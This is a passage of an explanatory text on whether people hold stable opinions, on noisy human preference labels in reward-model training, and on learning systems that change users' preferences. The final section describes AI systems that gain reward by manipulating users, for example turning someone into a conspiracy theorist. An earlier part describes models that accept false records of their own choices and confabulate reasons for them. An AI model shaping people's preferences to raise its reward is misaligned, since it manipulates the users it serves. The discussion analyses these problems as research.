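Setting this equal to 13/20 gives s = 0.3, so only three people in ten would have a real opinion. This all-or-nothing model almost perfectly fitted one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. It fitted the others less well, and Converse accepted that a few people had really changed their minds.

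Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, argue instead that answers change because single questions measure people's views imprecisely. Someone may have a steady view of how far the government should intervene in the economy but not know which point on a seven-point scale best expresses it, or may read a vague question differently the second time. When Ansolabehere and colleagues averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, people's positions looked much more stable.

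Zaller and Feldman reject both explanations. They note that "measurement error" has to account for half or more of the variation in typical answers, although nobody has said what the error consists of. In their account, most people hold a mixture of considerations, meaning reasons to favour one side or the other, and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Their example is Vincent Sartori, whom the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild had interviewed about a guaranteed income. He thought most rich people didn't deserve their money, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats", and he could not decide. It would be wrong to say that he had no opinion, or that he had a single one that the interview failed to measure.

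Suppose a woman has seven considerations in favour of a guaranteed income and three against, and answers with the first that comes to mind. The probability that she gives the same answer in two interviews is

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58,

even though her mixture of considerations has not changed. Her answers are even less stable than those of Converse's respondents, but they are not meaningless, because over many interviews she would favour the policy 70% of the time.

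### What averaging removes

A simple model helps to compare these explanations:

answer = lasting view + context effect + noise.

A person's lasting view is the part of their answers that stays the same across interviews. A context effect is the influence of the circumstances of a particular interview, such as an earlier question or that morning's news. Noise varies randomly from one question to the next.

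If the noise and context effects in different interviews are unrelated, only the lasting view links a person's answers over time. The correlation between answers in two interviews is then the share of the variation that comes from lasting views, whether the interviews are two years apart or four. The pattern that led Converse to conclude that some people answered as if tossing a coin could therefore also arise if everyone had a lasting view and gave noisy answers.

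Averaging several questions reduces the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k questions, which is the share of the variation in people's scores that isn't noise. If each question correlates with the others at r, then

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Ten questions that correlate with one another at 0.4 have a combined reliability of 4/4.6, or about 0.87, compared with only 0.4 for a single question. So a set of individually poor questions can produce a reliable scale, and weak correlations between single answers do not show that people lack views.

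But averaging cannot remove a context effect that pushes all ten answers in the same direction. Suppose that each answer has a variance of 1, made up of 0.25 from lasting views, 0.15 from a context effect that differs between people, and 0.6 from noise. The questions still correlate at 0.4, so the formula still gives 0.87. Averaging cuts the noise to 0.06, but leaves the other two parts as they were. Lasting views then account for

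0.25 / (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.06) ≈ 54%

of the variation in scores. Even with an unlimited number of questions, the share would rise only to 62.5%. A second interview in a different context would reveal the problem, because people's scores in the two interviews would correlate at only about 0.54.

Context effects can also shift nearly everyone the same way, in which case they may not affect the correlations. Zaller and Feldman cite a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% among people who had first answered a question about letting American reporters into Russia, which most of them favoured. Asking ten questions about communist reporters after that one would measure the shifted opinion more precisely.

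### Whose views last

Averaging also cannot show where the noise came from. Freeder, Lenz and Turney point out in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (2019) that averaging reduces random variation from any source, including variation in the opinions themselves. The woman with ten considerations would look quite stable if we averaged enough of her answers, even though the wording was never her difficulty.

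One way to tell the two sources apart is to compare people who know a lot about politics with people who know little. If vague questions cause the noise, both groups should be about equally unstable. Earlier researchers using tests of general political knowledge often found only modest differences, which seemed to support the measurement-error explanation.

Freeder and colleagues used a more specific test, counting people as knowing "what goes with what" on an issue if they placed the more liberal party or candidate to the left of the more conservative one in both interviews. Across six American and British surveys with four economic questions each, they averaged each person's answers and correlated the averages over time. The correlation was 0.82 for people who placed the parties or candidates correctly on all four issues and 0.34 for people who did so on none. Averaging four questions instead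 of using one made much less difference, raising the correlation from 0.45 to 0.62.

Correlations can mislead because they depend on how much people in a group differ. Those who knew the parties' positions had more extreme views, so the same amount of noise would lower their correlation less. Freeder and colleagues therefore also checked whether people stayed on the same side of an issue. They found that the same person was about 12 percentage points more likely to do so on issues where they knew the parties' positions. Because this comparison is within one person, general attentiveness to surveys cannot explain the difference.

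Freeder and colleagues conclude that only 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. That is close to the three in ten from Converse's figures, but it doesn't mean that everyone else answers at random. Even people who did not know the parties' positions had moderately stable views on abortion, for example. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, a study of panel surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, finds a surprising degree of stability at every level of political sophistication. The two results may conflict less than they seem, since Freeder and colleagues argue that broad measures of political knowledge miss the kind that matters.

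The direction of causation is also unclear. People who care about an issue may learn where the parties stand on it, or they may learn their party's position and adopt it. In the second case, the opinion lasts because their loyalty to the party lasts. Freeder and colleagues found stable opinions mainly among people who knew their party's position and agreed with it, which fits either explanation.

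Party loyalty is very stable. Americans' answers to a single question about which party they identify with usually correlate at 0.75 to 0.85 between interviews, about as well as a scale of 25 policy questions. Strandberg and colleagues cite a study by David Sears and Carolyn Funk in which party affiliation held steady over almost four decades and only a minority of individual attitudes fluctuated. Ideology may matter as well as party. In research that Michigan State University describes, people's ideological identity predicted stable positions on issues in both the United States and the Netherlands, but the strength of their party identity did so only in the Netherlands.

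A person can therefore be a lifelong Social Democrat and still give unreliable answers about petrol tax. This fits the election experiments, in which many voters accepted reversed policy answers but few or none changed sides.

### Was a reversed attitude ever real?

In their moral survey, Hall and colleagues posed the problem as a dilemma. If people endorse the opposite of an opinion moments after giving it, either most attitudes aren't real or most attitude scales are meaningless.

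We could accept the first option by making resistance to reversal a test of whether someone has an attitude at all. Hall and colleagues find this conclusion unappealing, because about half of Swedes would then have no articulated attitude towards the most visible moral issues of the day. The test would also disqualify much survey research, which often asks about topics people care far less about, such as nasal decongestants.

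The second option is that people have real attitudes which the original ratings failed to capture. Hall and colleagues reply that participants often argued convincingly for the reversed position, so we would have to persuade them that the first rating was accurate and the later one was not. This reply is weak, since people can argue well for a position they hold only because of a false record. Their better reply is that the accepted reversals were large, and psychologists routinely treat much smaller differences on such scales as meaningful.

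There are at least three ways to accept a reversal while having a lasting view. The dilemma depends on the assumption that someone with a real attitude, properly measured, would reject its opposite. If that were true, accepting a reversal would show that the lasting view in the model is zero.

The first explanation is poor memory. A man may oppose surveillance without remembering where he marked his answer. But poor memory cannot be the whole explanation, because he reads the statement aloud again and could consult his opinion afresh. He must also either not consult it or reach a different answer when he does.

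The result could be different if his views are mixed. When he sees his apparent agreement with surveillance, reasons in its favour come to mind, perhaps a recent terrorist attack. He really holds these reasons, which would explain why people argue so fluently for the other side. The false record then works like a context effect. If his lasting view is 1 point against surveillance and the record shifts him 2 points towards it, he will argue for it, and he may oppose it again once the effect wears off.

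Even someone with a clear view may accept an altered record of their answer if they trust the record more than themselves, like the people in the covert-detection experiments who attributed the mismatch to their own mistakes.

The 2018 experiments by Strandberg and colleagues allow a rough check on how many accepted answers had nothing behind them. A week after the first session, 12% of unaltered answers had changed sides in the first experiment and 17% in the second. Someone who answers by tossing a coin changes sides half the time, so coin-tossing can account for at most 24% of answers in the first experiment and 34% in the second. The tablet chose which answers to alter at random, so the altered answers should include about as many coin tosses. But people accepted about half of the altered answers. Even if they accepted every coin toss, the share of accepted answers in the first experiment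 with something steadier behind them must be at least

(51.6 − 24) / 51.6 ≈ 53%.

The same calculation gives about 31% for the second experiment.

These minimums may be too high. Participants had answered the same statements twice in the first session, and some may have remembered a random answer and repeated it a week later. With the 1980 American figures for Russia, random answers could account for nearly half of the total, and the minimum would fall almost to zero. But six months is long enough for some people to really change their minds. The calculation makes it doubtful that most accepted reversals come from people with no view, but it doesn't rule that out.

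Hall and colleagues also see a difficulty for theories in which moral judgements come from quick gut feelings and the arguments follow later. The invented arguments fit these theories well. But if people had a strong gut feeling against surveillance, a statement in favour of it should have felt wrong, though people with mixed feelings might not have noticed anything wrong.

### Chater's case against stored preferences

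Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist who has worked with the Lund group, makes a more radical argument in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018): people have no stored beliefs, motives or preferences to report. He argues that their brains improvise each answer, which they then mistake for something they have looked up. Readers can debate why Anna Karenina throws herself under a train, but there is no fact about her motives beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater thinks the same is true of real people, so if a real Anna had survived and explained herself, her explanation would have been one more interpretation.

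Choice blindness is part of his evidence. If people looked up their preferences, they should notice when a choice attributed to them doesn't match. Their ability to explain a choice they never made is no surprise if they make up an explanation to fit whatever they seem to have chosen.

Chater thinks that each improvisation draws on memories of earlier ones, much as a judge follows precedent, so people's choices are not random. Someone who has often voted for one party will tend to do so again. This lets him explain decades of party loyalty, but it also makes his position less radical than it appears. If precedents reliably lead a person to choose tea over coffee, in many settings and for many years, they explain most of what a stored preference was supposed to explain.

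A defender of preferences can say that a preference is only a disposition. On this view, someone prefers tea if they are inclined to choose it under a suitable range of conditions, just as a glass is fragile if it tends to break when dropped. The lasting view in the model need only be a disposition of this kind, not a stored answer. Long-term stability therefore counts against the claim that people have no preferences, but not against the claim that they work out each answer anew.

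Another reply is that precedents cannot explain every choice, since the first improvisation has none to follow. A child who spits out liquorice is responding to the taste. Chater can accept that sensations influence choices without accepting that they are preferences, but sensations still give some choices a basis that did not come from a false record of an earlier choice.

Choice blindness also supports Chater's argument less than he wants. People correct about half of the altered answers in many political experiments, and a theory of improvisation has to explain those cases too. Chater could say that people remember where they put their marks. Researchers could test this by showing people a rating for a statement they had never seen and telling them they had given it. People could not reject that rating by remembering their real one, because there would be none. If they rejected such ratings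 more often when the ratings clashed with their other opinions, they would have to be relying on something more general than memory of a particular answer.

### What the correction of strong answers implies

People correct reversals more often when their original answers were extreme or confident. This suggests that people hold lasting views of different strengths. If extreme answers were accidents of the moment, extremity should make little difference to whether people correct a reversal. But the evidence is only moderate, because the experimenters usually moved extreme answers further, which may have made the changes easier to notice.

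People in the moral survey did accept nearly a third of the reversals when they had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale, but this is less damaging than it looks. An extreme answer can owe part of its extremity to noise or context. If a single answer has a reliability of 0.4, lasting views account for all of that 0.4, and the average answer is 5, then the best estimate of the lasting view of someone who marks a 9 is

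5 + 0.4 × (9 − 5) = 6.6.

Some people who marked a 9 will really hold a view that strong, while others will be close to neutral, and their answers will be easy to reverse. The 6.6 is only an illustration, because the reliability of the moral questions is unknown.

Whether someone corrects one altered answer is also a noisy measure of how firmly they hold an opinion, because it depends on their attention and their trust in the form as well. With an ordinary question, researchers could average many responses from the same person, but that is much harder with altered answers, because a person who catches one starts to look for others.

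## Human preferences as training data

People who label data for language models answer questions much like those in the earlier experiments. HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic published in 2022, contains about 160,000 preference labels for training. The harm from unstable answers depends on how a reward model uses them.

### From a comparison to a score

Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score r, and the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

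P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1.39 gives 80%, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. During training, the computer adjusts the scores to reduce the loss

−log P(chosen ≻ rejected),

added up over all the labels. If the reward model gives A an 80% chance and the person chooses A, the loss is 0.22. If the person chooses B, it is 1.61. When 80 out of 100 people choose A, the total is smallest if the model's probability for A is exactly 0.8. With only one label per pair, the model has to pool evidence from similar pairs.

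The Bradley–Terry model allows for inconsistent answers. It assumes that people value one response more but sometimes pick the other, most often when the two are close in value. Someone who picks A 80% of the time will give the same answer on two independent occasions with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared AI responses to their own queries, and three days later they preferred the same response in 51 of 75 repeated comparisons, which is also 68%. But the rate would be the same if people had firm preferences about 36% of the pairs and chose at random for the rest, as in Converse's model of survey answers.

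The formula has no term for the wording of the question, the order of the responses or the person answering, so it assumes that wording and order don't affect the choice (invariance) and that annotators are interchangeable. It also assumes that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what else is available, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose users are equally likely to want a short answer or a long one. If we offer them one short answer and two nearly identical long ones, about half should still pick the short one, but the formula predicts a third. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) warn that algorithms built on this assumption can reward responses that people don't prefer.

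### Four things that can go wrong with a label

A label can mislead a reward model in at least four ways:

1. Recording errors: the person chose A, but the dataset says B.
2. Random noise: the person's answer varies from one occasion to the next, in no consistent direction.
3. Answers shaped by the question: the wording or display pushes many people the same way.
4. Preferences changed by answering: a person's earlier answers, or false beliefs about them, alter what they prefer later.

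Random recording errors are the easiest to analyse. Suppose a proportion P of people prefer A, and something flips a share e of the labels at random. A label will favour A if the person preferred A and the label survived, or if they preferred B and it flipped, so the proportion of labels favouring A is

P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = e + (1 − 2e)P.

With P = 0.8 and e = 0.3, this comes to 0.62. Most labels still favour A, so the ranking stays the same, as it always will if fewer than half of the labels flip. But A's lead in the scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49, and establishing that A is ahead takes about six times as many labels. Developers can therefore overcome this kind of noise by collecting more data.

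Suppose that 40% of people prefer A when the question is neutral, but the instructions mention thoroughness and A is the longer response, so 60% choose it. This reverses the ranking. Collecting ten thousand more labels this way would narrow the estimate to within about one percentage point of 60%, making the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

An answer that differs from the one people would give to a neutral question is wrong only if the neutral question is the right one to ask. If neither wording is better, as when people are asked either to choose between bets or to price them, the developer must decide which question better fits the system's purpose.

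If answering changes an annotator's preferences, her later labels may still be accurate. An annotator who wrongly believes that she keeps choosing long responses might come to like them, as people in the card experiments came to like faces they had rejected. Her later labels would then reflect a real preference that she didn't have when she started.

### Swapping an annotator's choice

Wu adapted the face experiment to data labelling. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF. After ten of the choices, they saw a page headed "You selected this response as the better one" and had to explain why. Four of these ten pages showed the response they had rejected. The pages didn't show the other response or whether the displayed one had been A or B, so participants had to rely on memory.

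The 50 participants detected 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of them missed all four of theirs. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had not reported any at the time described the swaps. This suggests that some had noticed without saying so, although they may have worked it out later.

Of the 182 explanations of undetected swaps, 42 drew on the swapped-in response, 69 drew on the participant's original choice, and 71 were too vague to tell. One participant had chosen an account of how Lucifer came to be called the morning star. The response swapped in for it said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". But such clear confabulation was in the minority, as in the pension experiment. Wu interprets the explanations that fit the original choice as implicit detection. A simpler possibility is that people wrote from memory and barely looked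 at the page.

The 9% figure shows that annotators rarely catch a wrong record, but it doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the swap came after the choice. An ordinary labelling platform stores the annotator's original click. Wu argues that it makes no difference whether people noticed, since anyone who stays silent produces the same corrupted label. But a label is corrupted only if something else has changed it before the annotator confirms it.

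Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, and people found the bug only by inspecting the data months after release. The swap experiment suggests that asking annotators to confirm or explain such records would not have revealed the bug much sooner, at least if they saw only the response marked as their choice.

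The result needs confirmation, since it comes from a single-author preprint. Language models classified the explanations, counting as detection only explicit statements that the response was not the one the person had picked. Two models agreed perfectly, which shows that the rule was easy to apply, but it may have missed subtler signs of suspicion. Many of the choices may also have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. The study collected no confidence ratings that could test this.

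### Language models as annotators

Developers can also have a language model compare the responses. Wu tested 15 models on 200 pairs each. Each model chose a response and gave its reasons. Wu then sent it a message such as "Great, so you preferred Response A" when it had chosen B, and asked for an explanation. Nine of the models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%.

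Explicit disagreement had a much larger effect. When the message named the choice correctly but claimed that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median acceptance rate was 91.4%. This figure covers 13 models, because a coding error invalidated this condition for the other two.

In another version, the models first gave only a letter, with no reasons. Acceptance of the false statement rose reliably in four of the 15 models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The abstract presents this as evidence that detection depends on shallow text matching, but six models almost never accepted the false statement in either version.

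These tests only loosely resemble choice blindness, because the model's original answer was still in the text it was processing. The closest human equivalent would be a participant with their completed form in front of them. The practical risk is also limited, because usually no one replies to an automated judge's verdict. The risk is more serious if developers check or refine the verdict through conversation.

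The 15 models date from 2024 and 2025, among them GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and all are well behind the strongest current ones. Newer studies test related abilities, though mostly on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" with an unrelated word while 19 such models wrote their answers. Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of the replies remarked on the odd word, but fewer than one in a thousand stated that a word had been substituted. Many gave an innocent explanation instead. After the benchmark inserted "rowboat" into an answer about the days of the week, the reply continued with an apology and a claim to have meant "That's all!"

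In contrast, *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B could tell when someone else had supplied the beginning of its answer, apparently by comparing the text with a stored trace of what it was going to write. The two results are compatible because the model in the second study was asked to look for inserted text, while Cetoli waited for a spontaneous remark.

Model judges may defer to whatever they read. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models multiple-choice questions that they had already answered correctly, this time adding a claim that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. The models switched to that answer 41.1% of the time, compared with 12.5% when the claim was that a majority had chosen it.

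Model judges agree with one another more than people do. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on 82% of comparisons between research ideas, compared with 44% for pairs of human annotators. But this agreement is a poor guide to what people want. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, automatic judges were far more likely than a person to choose responses that used that person's private details. A language model asked directly for a verdict predicted people's choices only 59.6% of the time.

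### Training on corrupted labels

To see how wrong labels affect a reward model, Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of HH-RLHF's training pairs. The wrong labels were simulated and did not come from annotators who had accepted a false record. Wu used two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

On untouched test pairs, Wu measured the reward margin, meaning the average lead of the response that people had chosen over the one they had rejected. It fell to half its original size at an estimated 16.3% corruption in the smaller model and 32.6% in the larger one. The smaller model's accuracy, the share of pairs it ranked the same way as the annotators, fell more slowly:

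| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

The abstract describes accuracy as "virtually unchanged", which is too strong. When 50% of the labels are swapped, they carry no information and accuracy falls to chance, so the largest possible drop is only about 17 points. Swapping 30% of the labels produced a quarter of that drop.

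The margin shrinks roughly as the flipping formula predicts. For pairs on which 60% to 90% of people agree, the formula predicts that the margin between the scores will halve once 19% to 25% of the labels are wrong. A smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful, because halving every score doesn't change the ranking. It matters more when developers weigh the score against something else, such as a penalty for changing the language model too much.

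These percentages also add to errors already in the dataset. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their annotators on about 63% of comparisons, from which Wu infers that 10% to 15% of the labels are noise. If every pair had a right answer, and researchers and annotators made mistakes independently and equally often, 63% agreement would mean that each group was wrong about a quarter of the time. Both estimates are uncertain, because some of the disagreement must be a matter of taste.

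In a further test, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to swap. Swapping the labels on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those on the pairs with the largest margins did much less damage. Wu concludes that choice blindness is especially harmful because people are most likely to accept a false record when the choice was close. But the test reversed every label in the chosen group. When a person has no preference, P = 0.5 and the flipping formula gives 0.5 for any e, so swapping their labels changes nothing. The damage therefore shows that the labels on the close pairs contained information, and reversing all of those labels is much worse than an unsure annotator getting some of them wrong.

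Finally, Wu used the reward models to select responses. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. A reward model selected the response it scored highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64, and the uncorrupted reward model then scored the selected response. With clean labels, selection raised this "gold" score by 0.335. With half of the labels swapped, selection did not raise the gold score, although the corrupted model's own scores for its selections kept rising as the number of available responses grew.

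The top score would rise even if the scores meant nothing, because the highest of 64 random numbers is usually much higher than the first. The test illustrates why a rising reward is no evidence of improvement. It can't show whether people would have liked the selected responses less, because the gold judge had learned from the same labels and would share any bias in them.

### How instructions and displays change labels

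Researchers usually find it hard to tell whether a change of wording has distorted people's preferences, because they don't know what the preferences were. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* by teaching participants what to value. Participants watched a vehicle move around a grid, where each move lost one point, a coin earned one and the destination earned 50. They then compared short stretches of two routes.

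People can sensibly make this comparison in two ways. Adding up the points earned within each stretch favours a vehicle that has picked up coins, while judging how good the driver's decisions were favours a vehicle that is heading efficiently for the destination. When the screen displayed either the points or a measure of how far the decisions fell short of the best ones, people's labels shifted towards the displayed figure, although nobody told them to use it. Each group had about 40 people.

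Changing only the question had a weaker effect. Three groups of nine people each answered a different question: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about outcomes reliably moved the labels towards counting points, but asking about decision-making made no reliable difference. In a later version with tunnels that led to random places, a question meant to draw attention to expected results instead moved people towards judging the decisions. The groups were tiny, and the statistical tests treated each label as separate evidence, so one unusual participant could have had a lot of influence on the results.

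A person with perfectly stable values might answer these questions differently simply because they are different questions. This is still a problem for training, because a reward model is trained on the assumption that the labels answer one particular question, and it will learn the wrong values if people were answering another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose training annotators to answer in the way the algorithm assumes.

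The objection is less plausible when two versions mean the same thing. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 281 cases in which the same person had rated two prompts with equivalent meanings. The cases came from PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

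In PRISM, another dataset of ratings, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 contradictions in PRISM and classified more than half as "non-attitudes", answers with no preference behind them. They chose these cases because the ratings conflicted, so the proportion doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are in general. The annotator who rated the greeting may instead have had a clear view that the reply was fine but no idea how many points to give it, much as people knew how unpleasant a noise was without knowing what to charge for hearing it.

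### When annotators disagree

Developers often combine several people's labels by taking the majority's choice, assuming that the minority made a mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on two datasets with several labels for each pair. They found conflicting preferences in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, after leaving out cases with only ties or slight preferences.

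They then read samples of the disagreements and sorted the causes into ten categories, which could overlap. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, people disagreed over whether a 356-word or a 53-word answer to a question about gold and silver necklaces was better. Unclear prompts contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements in both samples. Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Most of the conflicts therefore reflect what people want from an answer.

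A single score cannot show whether annotators are divided or indifferent. If half of them firmly want short answers and half firmly want long ones, P is 0.5, as it would be if nobody cared. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, because only annotators with firm preferences would consistently repeat their answers. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models scored the two responses in a pair about as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label.

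One proposal is to give each response a range of scores instead of a single score. This made it easier to identify pairs of responses that people disagree about, with a gain of 0.16 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The proposal doesn't address what a system should do after detecting that its users want different things.

Many other disagreements are only about whether there is a difference worth mentioning. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, pairs of human annotators agreed exactly on 44% of comparisons and gave opposite verdicts on 10%. In the other 46%, one annotator called a tie and the other picked a side. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained annotators with members of the public on 209 comparisons and found 70% agreement and 4.5% opposite judgements. If the form doesn't allow ties, people who see no difference have to pick a side, and their arbitrary choices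 look the same in the data as real preferences.

### Remedies

Asking annotators some questions twice shows how noisy their answers are, and it is affordable for a small sample. It can also show that a task produces consistent answers. When annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated the similarity of two responses again, in reversed order, no rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. Judging whether two texts are alike is probably easier than judging which one is better.

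Repeating a question exactly won't reveal a framing effect, so the second question has to use different wording, a different order or a different method. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compares people's separate ratings of two responses with their direct choice between them, which tests procedure invariance much as the old experiments with bets and prices did. Even varied questions miss differences in how people understand the task. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive", and both will pass every test of consistency.

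Using such tests to remove unreliable annotators can change which prompts are labelled harmful. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that it reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, which the researchers take as a sign that inconsistency skews ratings in one direction. But an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves, so the filter may select severe annotators as well as careful ones. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows whether filtering leads to better reward models.

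Confidence ratings take less effort to collect, since they need no second session. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called a response "much better" preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". With only 75 comparisons, the gap could be due to chance, but it fits the evidence that people are more likely to correct false records of confident answers. The researchers therefore used only the strong preferences to build and test their reward model, which left them with 291 of 821 judgements. Training data selected this way includes few close calls. Giving weaker preferences less weight, instead of removing them, would keep some of that information.

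Developers can also state the criteria in advance. In the same study, a language model proposed criteria from labelled examples, such as whether a response makes unwarranted assumptions about the user, and the researchers then used people's choices to estimate how much weight to give each one. The weighted criteria predicted strong preferences with 72.8% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for a language model's direct verdict. Criteria make it easier to see what a reward model rewards, but they may also change annotators' answers, as the grid experiments showed. An annotator who follows a checklist faithfully can therefore endorse a response that they wouldn't want to receive.

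Noise-corrected training tries to repair the labels mathematically. If a share e of them has flipped at random, developers can replace the usual loss with

−log[e + (1 − 2e) P(chosen ≻ rejected)],

which builds the flipping formula into the training. In the earlier example, the reward model would recover the true rate of 0.8 from labels that favour A only 62% of the time. Wu lists several methods of this general kind but doesn't test them.

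The developer has to know e, which is hard to determine. Labels that favour A 62% of the time could come from a true rate of 0.8 with 30% of labels flipped, from 0.7 with 20% flipped, or from 0.62 with none. The developer can estimate e from pairs with a known right answer, but people probably make fewer mistakes on those than on the difficult pairs that make up much of the data.

If the question has pushed people towards one response, the correction can increase the error. Suppose that 40% of people prefer A under neutral wording but 60% choose it under the developer's wording. A developer who blames random flips and sets e to 0.2 will calculate a true rate of (0.6 − 0.2)/0.6, or about 67%, which is further from 40% than the uncorrected figure.

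## Learning systems that change the preferences they learn

An annotator usually compares two texts and moves on, but a music service keeps learning from the same listeners while acting on what it has learned. Suppose a woman plays a jazz album by mistake. The service infers that she likes jazz and fills her home page with it under the heading "Because you love jazz". She hears more jazz and less of everything else, and may start to think of herself as a jazz fan. Her later plays are accurate evidence of her preference, but the service helped to create that preference.

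This is more than a measurement problem, because the right choice can depend on which preferences the system uses. Suppose a man values A at 6 and B at 5. Giving him A leaves these values unchanged, but giving him B changes them to 4 for A and 9 for B. The system should give him A if it uses his present preferences, but B if it uses the preferences he would have afterwards, because he would then enjoy B at 9 and A only at 6.

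More data would not help the developer decide which evaluation counts, because the example already assumes that the developer knows every number exactly. The numbers also leave out what B is. Many people would favour B if B were opera, but would favour A if B were a slot machine.

### A decision model in which preferences can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem into mathematical form. They began with the Markov decision process, the usual model of a system that makes a series of decisions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores each step and never changes. The goal is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

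Carroll and colleagues added the person's "cognitive state" θ, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate a step, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the transition probability becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

so an action can change the person as well as the world. A single step can now have several scores. If no policy is best by all the reward functions the person could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

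In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. Showing him one scores −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his new ones. A system that adds up his reactions as they happen scores −100 at the first step and +100 at each later one, so converting him produces a positive total from the third step. The same mathematics could describe an influence that most people would welcome, so the right objective may be impossible to determine from the structure of the problem.

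Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. The table shows each one applied to the choice between A and B, assuming the system makes one offer a day for ten days, the first B changes the man permanently, and offering nothing is worth 0 to him before and after the change.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Best offer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The man's on each day | B | Rewards making people easier to please |
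| Final reward | The man's at the end | B | Ignores his earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The man's at the start | A | Can lock in preferences he would outgrow |
| Natural shifts reward | His as they would have developed without the system | A | Gives up on helping him form better preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | His on each day, but the system may not alter how his preferences develop | A | Often leaves the system little to do |
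| Myopic reward | His today, ignoring the future | A | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the developer declares correct | Depends on the set | Someone must choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences he could come to have | A or B | Often permits only inaction |

Under the real-time objective, B is worth 5 on the first day and 9 on each of the other nine, a total of 86, compared with 60 for A. A system that planned only one day ahead would offer A, but over two days B is worth 14 and A only 12. Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this result for simple cases with two reward functions. If the long-run average reward after influencing someone is higher than the best available without influence, then influencing them becomes optimal once the system plans far enough ahead.

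Making systems optimize only for short-term results doesn't solve the problem, because some influence on users produces those results immediately. Clickbait gets a click today but reduces the user's trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid it.

A system with the initial-reward objective gains nothing from changing a person's preferences, because it never counts the new ones. This makes the objective seem safer, but satisfying the original preferences can itself change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he now rates every step at −10.

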